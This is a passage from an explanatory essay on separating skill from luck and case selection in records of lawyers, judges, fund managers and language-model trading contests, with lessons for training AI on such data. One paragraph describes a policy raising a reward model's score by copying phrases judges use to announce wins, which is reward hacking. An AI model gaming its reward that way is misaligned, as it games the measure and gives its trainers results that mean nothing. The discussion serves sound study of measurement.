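Other studies use a lottery to compare two ways of providing a lawyer. In Philadelphia, a clerk sends every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit public defender. Judges appoint private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied 3,157 of these defendants, who were charged between 1994 and 2005.

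Many defendants did not keep the lawyer they were assigned. Some hired their own, and the Defender Association had to give up cases in which, for example, it had once represented a witness. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would reintroduce selection bias, so Anderson and Heaton based their analysis on the original random assignment.

| | Drew an appointed lawyer | Drew a public defender |
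|---|---|---|
| Had a public defender at the formal arraignment | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Convicted of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |

Random assignment to a public defender raised the share of defendants who had one by 43.7 percentage points and cut the share sentenced to life by 6.7 points. If assignment affected sentences only by changing the lawyer, the whole reduction must come from the defendants whose lawyer it changed, so the effect on them is $6.7/0.437$, or about 15 points. Economists call this method instrumental variables. After adjusting for defendants' records and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated the effect at 16 points, a 62% cut in life sentences. They estimated that expected time in prison fell by 24%.

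The evidence for their other headline result, a 19% cut in murder convictions, is much weaker. The same division gives $2.2/0.437$, or 5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The adjustments raise the estimate to 11 points, or 19%, but it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for testing many outcomes. The share of defendants found guilty of at least one charge hardly changed.

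Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares people charged in the same case in San Francisco. The public defender's office avoids representing more than one defendant in a case because their interests may conflict, so the others get appointed lawyers. Among 7,164 defendants, those who got the public defender had 6.4% fewer convictions, 22% fewer prison sentences and prison terms about 10% shorter.

The public defender's office chose its client here rather than being assigned one at random. A lawyer from the office had about an hour before the hearing to read the police reports and decide. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that it tried to take the defendant in the most trouble, while representatives of the local bar association suspected it of taking the easier cases. Shem-Tov found no sign of either in the defendants' charges, records or demographics. The comparison may still understate the effect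 of having a public defender, because one who gets evidence thrown out can help every defendant in the case.

Without these designs, researchers would have underestimated the effect of public defenders in Philadelphia and overestimated it in San Francisco. In Philadelphia, an ordinary regression gave a reduction in life sentences of under 5 percentage points, less than a third of the instrumental-variables estimate. In San Francisco, a simple comparison of all defendants showed prison terms 33% shorter with a public defender, about three times the difference between defendants in the same case.

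### Does experience help?

In Las Vegas, ten more years in the office was associated with sentences 1.2 months shorter (17% of the average) and a 1.7-percentage-point lower chance of jail or prison. In Travis County, lawyers with higher value-added had less experience, and fewer of them had attended a top-20 law school, but the relationship was weak. Experience, law school and race together explained only 8% of the differences in value-added, and a direct test found no effect of experience on dismissals. In San Francisco, the appointed lawyers did worse than the public defenders, even though they had a median of 22 years' experience and the public defenders had 6.

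Random assignment cannot settle this disagreement, because it randomizes which clients lawyers get but not how much experience they have. Experienced lawyers are also those who stayed in the job, and Abrams and Yoon point out that their results will understate the value of experience if the best public defenders leave early and overstate it if the worst do. In Travis County, a private lawyer who still takes misdemeanour appointments after twenty years may be one who attracts few paying clients.

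The two studies also measured different things. Abrams and Yoon counted years in one office, where a lawyer learns about the local prosecutors and judges as well as the law. The Travis County lawyers averaged 21 years of experience, so if lawyers learn most of what they need in their first five years, the data would barely show it. Shortening felony sentences and getting misdemeanours dismissed may also take different skills.

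I would not put much weight on the Las Vegas estimate's precision either.

The comparison by experience covers only 76 lawyers, but the published margins of error appear to treat their 11,866 cases as independent evidence. Following the same lawyers as they gain experience would be a better test than comparing veterans with newcomers.

### Judges and juries

Federal courts generally promise to assign criminal cases at random within a courthouse, so over many cases, judges who share a courthouse should have roughly similar caseloads. TRAC, a nonprofit that collects government records, therefore compares only judges in the same courthouse in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*.

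The widest gaps between judges are in asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. The gaps were still wide in TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, one judge granted 4.8% of applications and another granted 97.1%. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

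These grant rates are not adjusted for differences between cases, so some of the gap may come from the cases each judge heard. Some may also come from timing. The national grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, so a judge who heard most cases before the drop will look more generous than one who heard most of them after it. But timing and caseloads seem unlikely to explain all of a 92-point gap.

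A judge's influence also depends on how much freedom the law allows. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Yang used the random assignment of cases to compare judges and found that the differences between them had doubled since the ruling. A developer who had given each judge a fixed baseline would have had to re-estimate every baseline after 2005.

The pool of potential jurors on a given day is also close to a random draw, though the final jury is not, because lawyers can strike people from it. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), by Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson, used this variation in jury pools to study felony trials in Florida. When the pool was all White, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

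### Putting lawyers and judges on one scale

The 92-point gap between San Francisco judges is the distance between two extremes, while the 2.4 points for Travis County lawyers is a standard deviation, so the two figures don't show that judges matter forty times as much. If the 180 lawyers' effects follow a bell curve, the best and worst of them should be about 13 points apart. Even 13 and 92 aren't directly comparable, because they come from different courts, with different kinds of case and different definitions of success.

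Comparing judges and prosecutors in the same cases is fairer. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises a study by Cassia Spohn and co-authors that does this for 2,686 federal criminal cases in Minnesota, Nebraska and southern Iowa. Sentences varied by as much as 6.5 months between judges and by a year between prosecutors. A defence lawyer's results may therefore depend more on the prosecutor than on the judge. But the study does not cover defence lawyers, and some prosecutors may have handled more serious cases than others.

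Boldt (2019) includes defence lawyers and finds that they, the judges and the prosecutors all affect federal criminal cases. Dividing the credit among them may be impossible even in principle. Bellin and Turner (2024) argue that no single actor controls a sentence in a system where 95% of convictions come from guilty pleas. A prosecutor's offer depends partly on what the judge would do after a trial, so a harsh judge can lengthen a sentence that the lawyers negotiated.

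*How Eviction Court Governs* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports that in Philadelphia, differences between judges account for 0.4% of the variation in whether a tenant loses by default, and differences between tenants' lawyers account for 3.6%. But the two figures come from different sets of cases, and this measure rises with the number of people compared, even if they are all equally good. The judges and lawyers also weren't assigned to cases at random.

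### Checking the lottery

Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether Philadelphia's eviction judges received cases at random. If they did, facts fixed before assignment, such as the size of the landlord's claim, should not predict which judge gets the case. Researchers call this test a balance check. Cases from different months or courtrooms may differ even when assignment is random, so the check compares judges only within a group of similar cases, called an assignment cell.

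Four of the five kinds of cell tested grouped cases by courtroom and by month, week, day or hour. All four had imbalances that a fair lottery would produce less than once in a hundred million tries. The fifth kind grouped cases by courtroom, day and whether the parties had lawyers. It came much closer to balance, but it covered only 29.6% of the cases with a known judge, and the typical cell held three cases. Some landlords' lawyers also appeared before particular judges far more often than chance would explain, which makes the judge a confounder when measuring those lawyers' skill.

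The criminal studies did better, although none of their checks is conclusive. Abrams and Yoon tested only the defendant's sex, age and race. Anderson and Heaton compared 29 characteristics and found a few differences, such as more past theft charges among those who drew the public defender, but no more than chance would explain. In Travis County, judges could override the rotating list until 2015, so Mikdash and colleagues had to identify and drop the 11% of cases that judges had assigned by hand. A balance check covers only recorded characteristics, so it cannot rule out, for example, that one lawyer's clients had better alibis.

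### Which acts made the difference

Even perfectly random assignment measures the combined effect of everything that differs between lawyers, including their pay and staffing. In Philadelphia, the Defender Association gave each murder defendant it represented two salaried lawyers, with investigators as needed. Appointed lawyers got a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Extra preparation earned them nothing more. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that appointed lawyers prepared less. That is a plausible explanation for the difference in results, but the lottery did not vary preparation separately from pay or staffing.

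Public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and a plea to a lesser charge can avoid a life sentence. Comparing the two kinds of lawyer separately in pleas and in trials would reintroduce the selection bias that random assignment had removed, because the lawyers on each side chose which cases to settle. Anderson and Heaton note that public defenders could be worse at both bargaining and trials and still get shorter sentences, if they were better at judging which cases to take to trial.

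Mikdash and colleagues examined how the best lawyers got their results. Compared with other lawyers, those in the top tenth won more dismissals for Black defendants than for White ones. They did not seem to achieve this by filing more motions or going to trial more often, although those estimates are imprecise. The extra dismissals came before trial, mostly on hard-to-prove charges with uncertain outcomes. This suggests that the lawyers' dealings with prosecutors made the difference, but court records do not show what they said to each other.

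Training a policy on results from such a court would raise the same credit-assignment problem. For example, finding out whether an early call to the prosecutor helps would require randomising the call itself, so that the same policy makes it in half its cases.

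## What lawyers' win-loss records show and what distorts them

Few lawyers get their cases by lottery. Most records mix a lawyer's skill with the kind of case that the lawyer tends to take, and this can reverse the ranking of two lawyers. Suppose that A and B have each finished 100 cases, and that someone has sorted the cases into easy and hard ones:

| | Easy cases won | Hard cases won | All cases won |
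|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Lawyer B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

B wins more often than A in both easy and hard cases, but A's overall win rate is 25 percentage points higher because A mostly took easy cases and B mostly took hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each lawyer took 50 easy and 50 hard cases and kept the same win rate in each kind, A would win 50% overall and B 55%. In the contest formula, a hard case lowers either lawyer's log-odds of winning by about 2.2 compared with an easy one, while B's extra skill raises them by less than 0.3.

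The correction is simple here only because the cases are already sorted by difficulty. Real court records don't include difficulty. Even if they did, 200 cases would be too few to show that B is better, since the margin of error on each five-point gap is about 20 points either way.

### Scoring firms by the opponents they beat

Court records show who was on the other side. A Bradley–Terry model uses this to estimate each lawyer's score, choosing the scores that make the results most likely.

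Suppose firm X wins 7 of its 10 cases, all against a weak firm W, and firm Y wins 5 of 10, all against a strong firm S. S has beaten W in 8 of 10 cases. X has the better record, but Y is evenly matched with S, which is a 4-to-1 favourite against W. Y should therefore also be a 4-to-1 favourite against W, while X is only a 7-to-3 favourite. From this, the model predicts that Y would beat X 63% of the time, although the two have never met. Without the cases between S and W, the model could not compare X and Y.

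With thousands of firms, different chains of results imply conflicting scores, so no set of scores fits them all exactly. One way to find the best fit is to give every firm the same starting score and calculate how many cases each should have won against its opponents. The algorithm raises the scores of firms that won more than that, lowers the others, and repeats until expected and actual wins match. Alone, this procedure would give an infinite score to a firm that won all three of its cases. Mojon and colleagues avoid this with a statistical prior, which in effect gives every firm one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. Three wins out of three against average opponents then count as four out of five.

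Their version also allows for the advantage that defendants have in court, and for luck. If firm $A$ represents the plaintiff and firm $B$ the defendant in a case of type $m$, then

$$\rho=\sigma\big(S_A-(S_B+\epsilon_m)\big),\qquad P(A\text{ wins})=q_m\,\rho+(1-q_m)(1-\rho).$$

$S_A$ and $S_B$ are the firms' scores, and $\epsilon_m$ is the defendant's advantage in that type of case. The model first picks a favourite, which is $A$ with probability $\rho$. The favourite then wins with probability $q_m$. If $q_m$ is 0.5, the firms' scores make no difference to the result. The fitted values were:

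| Type of case | Won by defendants | Defendant's advantage $\epsilon_m$ | Favourite wins $q_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 86.0% | 2.03 | 0.86 |
| Labour | 73.7% | 1.99 | 0.96 |
| Other | 75.2% | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 70.4% | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | 85.0% | 0.32 | 1.00 |

In a contract case between equally good firms, for example, these numbers give the defendant an 81% chance of winning.

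The data cover 60,540 civil lawsuits in American federal courts and 54,541 law firms. Most firms appear too rarely to score, so the researchers removed the least active ones until about 30 pairings of opposing firms remained per firm, which left 2,064 firms. They fitted the scores to the earlier cases and tested them on the later ones. A lawsuit with three firms on each side counts as nine pairings, all with the same result. The 63,115 pairings used for fitting come from only 8,687 cases, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate cases would be.

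The scores had almost no correlation with three published rankings of law firms. This is not very surprising, since none of those rankings is designed to measure wins in court. Vault asks law firm associates which firms are prestigious, ALM's Global 200 uses financial figures and headcount, and Embroker considers factors such as courtroom technology and environmental policy.

Defendants won 83% of the test cases, so always predicting a win for the defendant would be right 83% of the time. Mojon and colleagues call this baseline difficult to beat and do not report a higher accuracy over all cases. Instead, they removed defendants' wins from the test until each side had won half. On this balanced sample, their scores beat the 50% expected from guessing by nearly 10%, while the best of the published rankings beat it by less than 3%. In the full set of test cases, defendants won clearly less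 often than 83% where the model had predicted poor chances for them. A firm's past results therefore help to predict its future ones, but only modestly.

### What else a firm's score measures

A score can predict future results without measuring skill. If lawyers A and B faced average opponents in all their cases, this model would put A a full point ahead of B, because it corrects for opponents but not for the merits of the cases. It also doesn't account for the judge. The researchers tested their method on synthetic lawsuits, where it recovered the true ranking well, but they paired the firms at random, so the test cannot show what happens when strong firms get strong cases.

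The tort cases suggest that this matters. Defendants won them about as often as civil rights cases, but the model gives a tort defendant only a 58% chance of winning when the firms are equal. In the model, better defence firms account for most of the gap between that figure and the actual win rate. (The comparison is rough because the win rates cover all cases, while the model's estimates cover only those between the busiest firms.) Defence firms may be better, but weak claims would produce the same results.

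The data barely distinguish these explanations, because most firms work mainly for plaintiffs or mainly for defendants. If no firm ever changed sides, adding one point to every defence firm's score and subtracting one from every $\epsilon_m$ would leave all the predictions unchanged. The division of credit between the firms and being the defendant therefore depends only on the prior and the firms that work for both sides.

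A $q_m$ of 1 means that the model adds no randomness beyond what the curve already includes, which is a lot. That value could fit the results even if every law firm were equally good, so the high values of $q_m$ don't support Mojon and colleagues' further conclusion that firms strongly influence results.

The researchers consider the possibility that clients hire the best firms for the hardest cases, but argue that few clients know enough to do so. Firms also choose clients, however. Plaintiffs' firms often work for a share of the winnings and earn nothing if they lose, so they have a strong reason to turn down weak claims. The researchers argue that firms would find the ranking hard to manipulate, because beating only weak opponents limits how high a score can go. They are right about weak opponents, but a firm could still raise its score by accepting only strong cases, which the model doesn't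 adjust for.

Ferrell, Manconi and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate Litigation, Governance, and the Role of Law Firms*, tried to measure how much of a top firm's record comes from its cases. They collected 35,138 lawsuits against companies listed in the United States. They classed a plaintiffs' firm as a star if it was among the top ten in its field by total settlements over the previous five years. The stars' settlements were 48% larger than other firms', or 39% larger after adjusting for differences between the companies they sued.

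To estimate what each case was worth regardless of who brought it, the researchers used the defendant's litigation insurance, which companies buy before they know who will sue them. After they controlled for insurance, the star firms' advantage shrank to about 7%. For an average settlement of $24.5 million, the total gap is $9.6 million. The researchers attribute $1.6 million of that to the star firm and as much as $8 million to the kind of case it attracts.

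I would treat that split as an upper limit on the role of case selection.

The benchmark is the amount the insurer paid towards the settlement, and a lawyer who gets more money out of a company will often get more out of its insurer too. Subtracting the insurer's payment can therefore remove some of the effect of the lawyer's skill. This is the mistake described earlier for baselines, which should include only facts the learner could not have affected. Ferrell and colleagues ran several checks and got similar results, but they knew the insurance payment for only 1,572 of 18,100 settled lawsuits.

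They also found that when a firm becomes a star, its settlements grow but its performance relative to the insurance benchmark does not improve. This suggests that fame brings a firm bigger cases, which then add to its fame, although the finding depends on that benchmark.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

Mojon and colleagues had data only on cases with a published judicial opinion, which leaves out private settlements. Priest and Klein's theory explains how this skews the sample. As Lera and colleagues summarise it, two sides go to trial when their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than a settlement would save them.

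Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the plaintiff sees a 60% chance of winning, they expect to gain $45,000 from a trial after costs. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50%, they expect to lose $65,000, including costs. Any settlement between those two sums suits both sides. But if the plaintiff sees an 80% chance and the defendant puts it at 40%, the plaintiff will accept no less than $65,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $55,000, so they go to court.

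Large disagreements of this kind are most likely in close cases. In the contest formula, overestimating the merits of an evenly balanced case by one point raises the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 73%. The same mistake about a case with a 98% chance of winning raises the estimate to only 99%.

Settlement can hide a lawyer's skill almost completely. If both sides know that the plaintiff has hired a brilliant lawyer, they raise their estimates of the plaintiff's chances by similar amounts. They disagree no more than before, so the case still settles, but for a larger amount. Public data rarely include settlement amounts, and the lawyer's skill may hardly affect their record at trial.

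Lera and colleagues' data only partly support the idea that clear cases settle. They measured how uncertain each case's result looked from the court record. Only about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third where uncertainty was greatest. That fall fits the theory. They suggest the share is low among the most predictable filings because many defendants facing near-certain defeat never contest the claim, and judges dismiss many hopeless claims. Some of the pattern comes from the measure itself, because near-certain forecasts are usually of a win or a loss and rarely of a settlement.

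The same study counts a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the court record shows only a dismissal. Training on these data would therefore give a lawyer who negotiated an excellent private settlement the same reward as one whose case the judge threw out.

### What the court record predicts

A good forecast of each case could be used to correct lawyers' records for the merits of their cases. Lera and colleagues used a model to forecast outcomes at every stage of 102,721 cases, based on 835,190 filings and orders, and 61% of the forecasts were correct. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance were right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty produced one.

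The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful information, while the identities of the judge and the law firms added comparatively little. A simpler model that used only basic facts, such as the court, the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was right 58% of the time.

The extra information helped most in easy cases. In the most predictable group of filings, the two models rarely disagreed, but when they did, the full model was correct 90% of the time and the simple model 2%. In the hardest group, where a lawyer's work should matter most, they disagreed on 45% of filings and were correct about equally often.

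These results are hard to reconcile with a ranking in which law firms matter a lot, even though two of the same researchers worked on both studies. One explanation is that a firm's score partly reflects the kind of case it takes, which can be read directly from the court record. Another, from Lera and colleagues, is that good lawyers may write better pleadings, so a model that uses the pleadings already accounts for the lawyers' skill. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

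Their findings also raise a problem for the method described earlier, which credits each move in a lawsuit with the change in the chance of winning. Among cases of similar length, the forecasts did not become more certain as more documents arrived. If forecasts become little more certain before the judgment, the method will give most of the credit to the final decision and little to the motions and depositions that led to it.

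### Learning the habits of one judge

Judges may matter more where the law gives them more freedom. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate. The law lists factors for judges to consider but does not rank them. The data contain 18,937 rulings, one for each child. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings and a general model on the rulings of all the other judges, then compared the models on cases not used in training.

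With one training method, the specialist model beat the general model for all 13 judges, by an average of about five points on a 100-point score that weights the three possible outcomes equally. With each of two other methods, it did better for 9 of the 13. This is decent evidence that the judges' rulings differ in some way.

The headline comparison, 92.85 for the best specialist model against 82.63 for the general model, exaggerates the difference. The two scores come from different methods and different test cases, and the higher score is based on only 63 rulings by one judge. When the method behind that higher score was run again, the general model scored 88.6 on the same judge's cases and the specialist scored 86.5. A model trained on the cases of a judge in Caen also scored 87 on those of a judge in Lyon, slightly more than the model trained on the Lyon judge's cases.

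Factors other than the judges' preferences could have helped the specialist models. Eleven of the 13 judges sat in only one city, so their models may have learned local conditions. Siblings' cases also tend to have the same facts and result. If one child's ruling was in the training data and a sibling's was in the test data, a specialist model could score well by recognising the family, and the general model would not have had that help.

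A developer might use such models to set a separate baseline for each judge, but that could be illegal in France. Since 2019, French law has forbidden reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words before linking them to any results.

### Training on court archives

Court archives are attractive as training data because they contain many documents with known results. The simplest approach would be to train a model to imitate the winners' briefs. In data like those of Mojon and colleagues, about four-fifths of those briefs would come from defendants, so the model would learn to write like a defence lawyer. Measuring each result against a baseline for that side and type of case removes this particular error.

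Cases of the same type would still differ in their merits. A developer could compare each result with a forecast made just before the brief arrived. A forecast based on the complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) is a reasonably good baseline for a defence lawyer's first brief, because the other side wrote the complaint, but a bad one for the plaintiff's lawyer, whose own skill went into it. Such forecasts also leave out what clients tell their lawyers in private, which may be why a good lawyer took the case. Only random assignment of lawyers or drafts to cases deals with these hidden differences.

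The text of a judgment can also give away the verdict. Mojon and colleagues used this to train a model that labels who won from judges' opinions, with over 91% accuracy. But the same text is useless for testing whether a model can forecast a case, since nobody has it before the decision. Zambrano gives the example of France's highest civil court, which typically introduces the losing argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the ruling. Sulea and colleagues reported up to 98.6% accuracy in predicting the court's decisions from text, and Zambrano suspects that their models picked up such cues.

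If a developer used such a predictor as a reward model, the policy could raise its reward by copying phrases that judges use when they announce a win, even though those phrases wouldn't help persuade a real judge.

Removing stock phrases is not enough, because judges choose which facts to mention after they have decided the case. Zambrano tried to avoid the problem by having a language model reduce each case to a list of facts, such as whether a parent had a job or lived near the school. But the list includes whether each parent was fit to care for the child, and the language model took its answers from the judgments. A judge who has decided against a father has a reason to describe him as unfit. This may explain some of the high accuracy, and also some of the specialists' advantage if each judge justifies results in their own way.

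Lera and colleagues took stricter precautions, removing the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date. They calculated the past records of judges and firms only from cases that had ended before the new one began. They also trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, keeping each case's documents together.

A language model can still have seen a case's outcome before the developer's training begins, because its original training text may include the ruling or news reports about it. Kapoor and colleagues describe how the original GPT-4 solved most problems that a programming competition site published before the model's training data ended, but failed on later ones. A developer who tests a model on old lawsuits could similarly mistake memory for legal judgment. The test should therefore use cases that courts decided after the model's training data ended.

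## Investment returns as a measure of skill

Fund managers leave better records than lawyers do. Every fund reports its return monthly in the same units, and no private settlements are missing from the record. But a fund's return still depends on other investors, as Fama and French (2010) show in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. All investors together own the whole market. Before costs, people who hold index funds earn the market's return because those funds own a little of everything, so the remaining investors must also earn it on average. If one of them beats the market by $1 million, the others together fall short by the same amount. A manager whose skill stays the same will therefore earn less as rivals improve.

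The return also depends on which kinds of shares do well that year. A manager who always buys smaller companies will look good when their shares rise faster than those of large companies, as they did in the first half of 2026 (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*).

Analysts try to remove this second influence by comparing the fund with a mix of passive investments that moves in the same way. They call the remaining difference alpha. Fama and French estimate it from monthly returns with the regression

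$$R_{\text{fund}}-R_f=\alpha+b\,(R_M-R_f)+s\,\text{SMB}+h\,\text{HML}+e.$$

$R_f$ is the return on Treasury bills and $R_M$ is the market's return. SMB is the return on small companies minus that on big ones, HML is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus that on expensive ones, and $e$ is what remains unexplained. A longer version adds momentum, the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers. If bills pay 4%, the market returns 14% and small companies beat big ones by 5 points, a fund with $b=1.1$, $s=0.4$ and $h=0$ should return $4+11+2=17\%$. If the fund returns 18%, its alpha is one point, although it has beaten the market by four.

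Alpha is the actual result minus a baseline, and the baseline is fairly safe because a single fund can hardly affect the return on all small companies. However, the regression treats $b$, $s$ and $h$ as constant, so alpha can misstate the skill of a manager who moves into small companies just before they rise. The regression also does not adjust for the strength of the other traders.

### How long a record has to be

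The t-statistic is the estimated alpha divided by its standard error. If $\sigma$ is the tracking error (the standard deviation of the fund's yearly return around its benchmark), a manager with a true edge of $\alpha$ can expect a t-statistic of $\alpha\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ after $T$ years. To reach 2, the usual threshold, the record has to last

$$T=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

years. With an edge of 2% a year and a tracking error of 10%, that is 100 years. With a tracking error of 5%, it is 25.

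Even then, a manager with a real 2% edge would miss the threshold about half the time. Detecting the edge with 80% probability, the standard used earlier for comparing two policies, would take 196 years in the first case and 49 in the second. The funds in Fama and French's main sample lasted a little over nine years on average.

### Luck and skill among fund managers

Fama and French avoided this problem by studying 3,156 American funds together. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, to simulate managers with no skill beyond covering costs. They then drew 273 months at random from 1984 to 2006, recalculated every fund's t-statistic, and repeated this 10,000 times. If real managers differ in skill, the best real records should be better than the best simulated ones, and the worst should be worse.

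After fees, the worst funds did much worse than luck alone would produce, and the best funds did no better. The fund at the 95th percentile had a t-statistic of 1.54, compared with an average of 1.68 in the simulations. Before fees, the fund at that percentile had a t-statistic of 2.04, which suggests some skill, although about 8% of the simulations did at least as well. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. By that estimate, a manager with a true alpha of 2% a year would be in the top 6%.

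*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how many funds that look skilled are just lucky. In its illustration, 75% of funds have zero alpha after costs, 2% are skilled and the rest are unskilled. A zero-alpha fund has a 5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.65, so luck puts 3.75% of all funds above that threshold. A skilled fund has a 91% chance, which adds another 1.8%. Two-thirds of the funds that look skilled are therefore lucky.

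"False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance" examined 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006 and classed 75.4% as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled after expenses. Before expenses, the skilled share was 9.6%. The share that was skilled after expenses had been 14.4% in early 1990. Managers may have got worse, but the share could also have fallen because their competitors got better.

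These estimates probably miss a lot of skill. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) tested the method on simulated funds, and it classed 65% of those with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as zero-alpha. This is unsurprising because, by the arithmetic above, most records are far too short to reveal a 2% edge.

Estimates of skill also depend on how researchers simulate luck. Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, which preserves the tendency of funds to rise and fall together. An earlier method by Kosowski and co-authors does not preserve this, so it gives a narrower range of lucky results. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British funds. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under the earlier method, and all failed under Fama and French's.

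### Whether top funds stay on top

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from index funds, tracks how long funds keep their rank. Its latest annual report, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, found that none of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if rankings were random, each fund would have a $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%, chance of staying there all four years, and on average fewer than one of the 164 would stay.

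The same report does show persistence over a shorter period. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Skill could explain this, but so could the same kind of share doing well in all three years.

The figures for longer periods favour the second explanation. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter over 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter over 2023–2025. Only 6% of the earlier top quarter stayed there. If results were luck, about a quarter of each group would have reached the top, and if they reflected lasting skill, the good funds would have stayed there. A reversal this large suggests that market conditions changed to favour strategies that had previously done badly. A model trained on raw returns up to 2022 could have learned to copy funds that would rarely be in the top quarter over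 the next three years.

Failed funds also disappear from many records. Fund companies closed or merged 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American share funds within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter. Morningstar avoids the resulting bias by counting closed funds as failures. By that measure, only 21% of active funds survived and beat passive alternatives over the ten years to 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers face shrinking odds of beating indexes, Morningstar finds*.

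### Trading contests between language models

Contests between language models last weeks rather than decades. The startup Nof1 began Alpha Arena in October 2025 by giving six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. All six got the same instructions and price data, and their goal was to make as much profit as possible, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. A second round put eight models through four different contests trading American technology shares, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026). In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios at live prices, in shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

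| Contest | Length | Available bets | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | About 17 days | 6 cryptocurrencies | −59% to +22% |
| Alpha Arena, second round | 2 weeks | US technology shares | 6 of 32 results in profit |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 50 trading days | 15 US shares | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 50 trading days | 10 yes-or-no questions | −58% to +21% |

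The models made thousands of decisions, but far fewer independent bets. In one of Nof1's examples, Claude reviewed a bitcoin position 443 times in under 16 hours and kept it every time, which amounts to one bet. Bets on assets that move together also count for less. If $N$ equal bets have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At an assumed correlation of 0.7, bets on six cryptocurrencies count as about 1.3 independent bets. Adding more traders doesn't solve this. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 AI agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days, all choosing from the same 12 tokens.

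Partway through Alpha Arena's first round, two models had more than doubled their money. A blog post, *Zero alpha* (2025), simulated random trading in the same assets and found that it matched the leader's profit about 10% of the time. The leader was the best of six models, and at least one of six independent random traders would have done that well 47% of the time. The market then turned, and only Qwen3 Max, with $12,231, and DeepSeek, with $10,489, finished in profit, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

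Their lead did not last. The news site Aigazine put both at about $5,950 shortly after the second round, which a new model, Grok 4.20, had won. The market and the instructions had also changed, so this is not a clean test of persistence. LiveTradeBench offers a better comparison because the same models traded both shares and Polymarket contracts over the same 50 days. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's risk-adjusted results in the two markets. GPT-4.1 did best in shares, gaining 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket.

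Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models were just guessing by recalculating returns as if each model had acted several days late. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about two percentage points, which suggests the models were responding to useful news. For shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured luck by running the same model repeatedly. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended an average of 5.2 points apart. That is more than the gap between first and last place among LiveTradeBench's 21 share portfolios, although the two tests covered different periods. Across 91 runs of six models, Wang found no statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to styles such as small companies accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and the shares the models chose did no better than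 random shares from the same sector.

The software around a model can also matter more than the model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites this finding from Agent Market Arena, a live contest that tested four agent designs and five models. Public contests may miss successful systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former hedge-fund data scientist quoted by ThinkAdvisor, expects anyone whose trading agent works to keep quiet about it.

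### Testing on prices the model remembers

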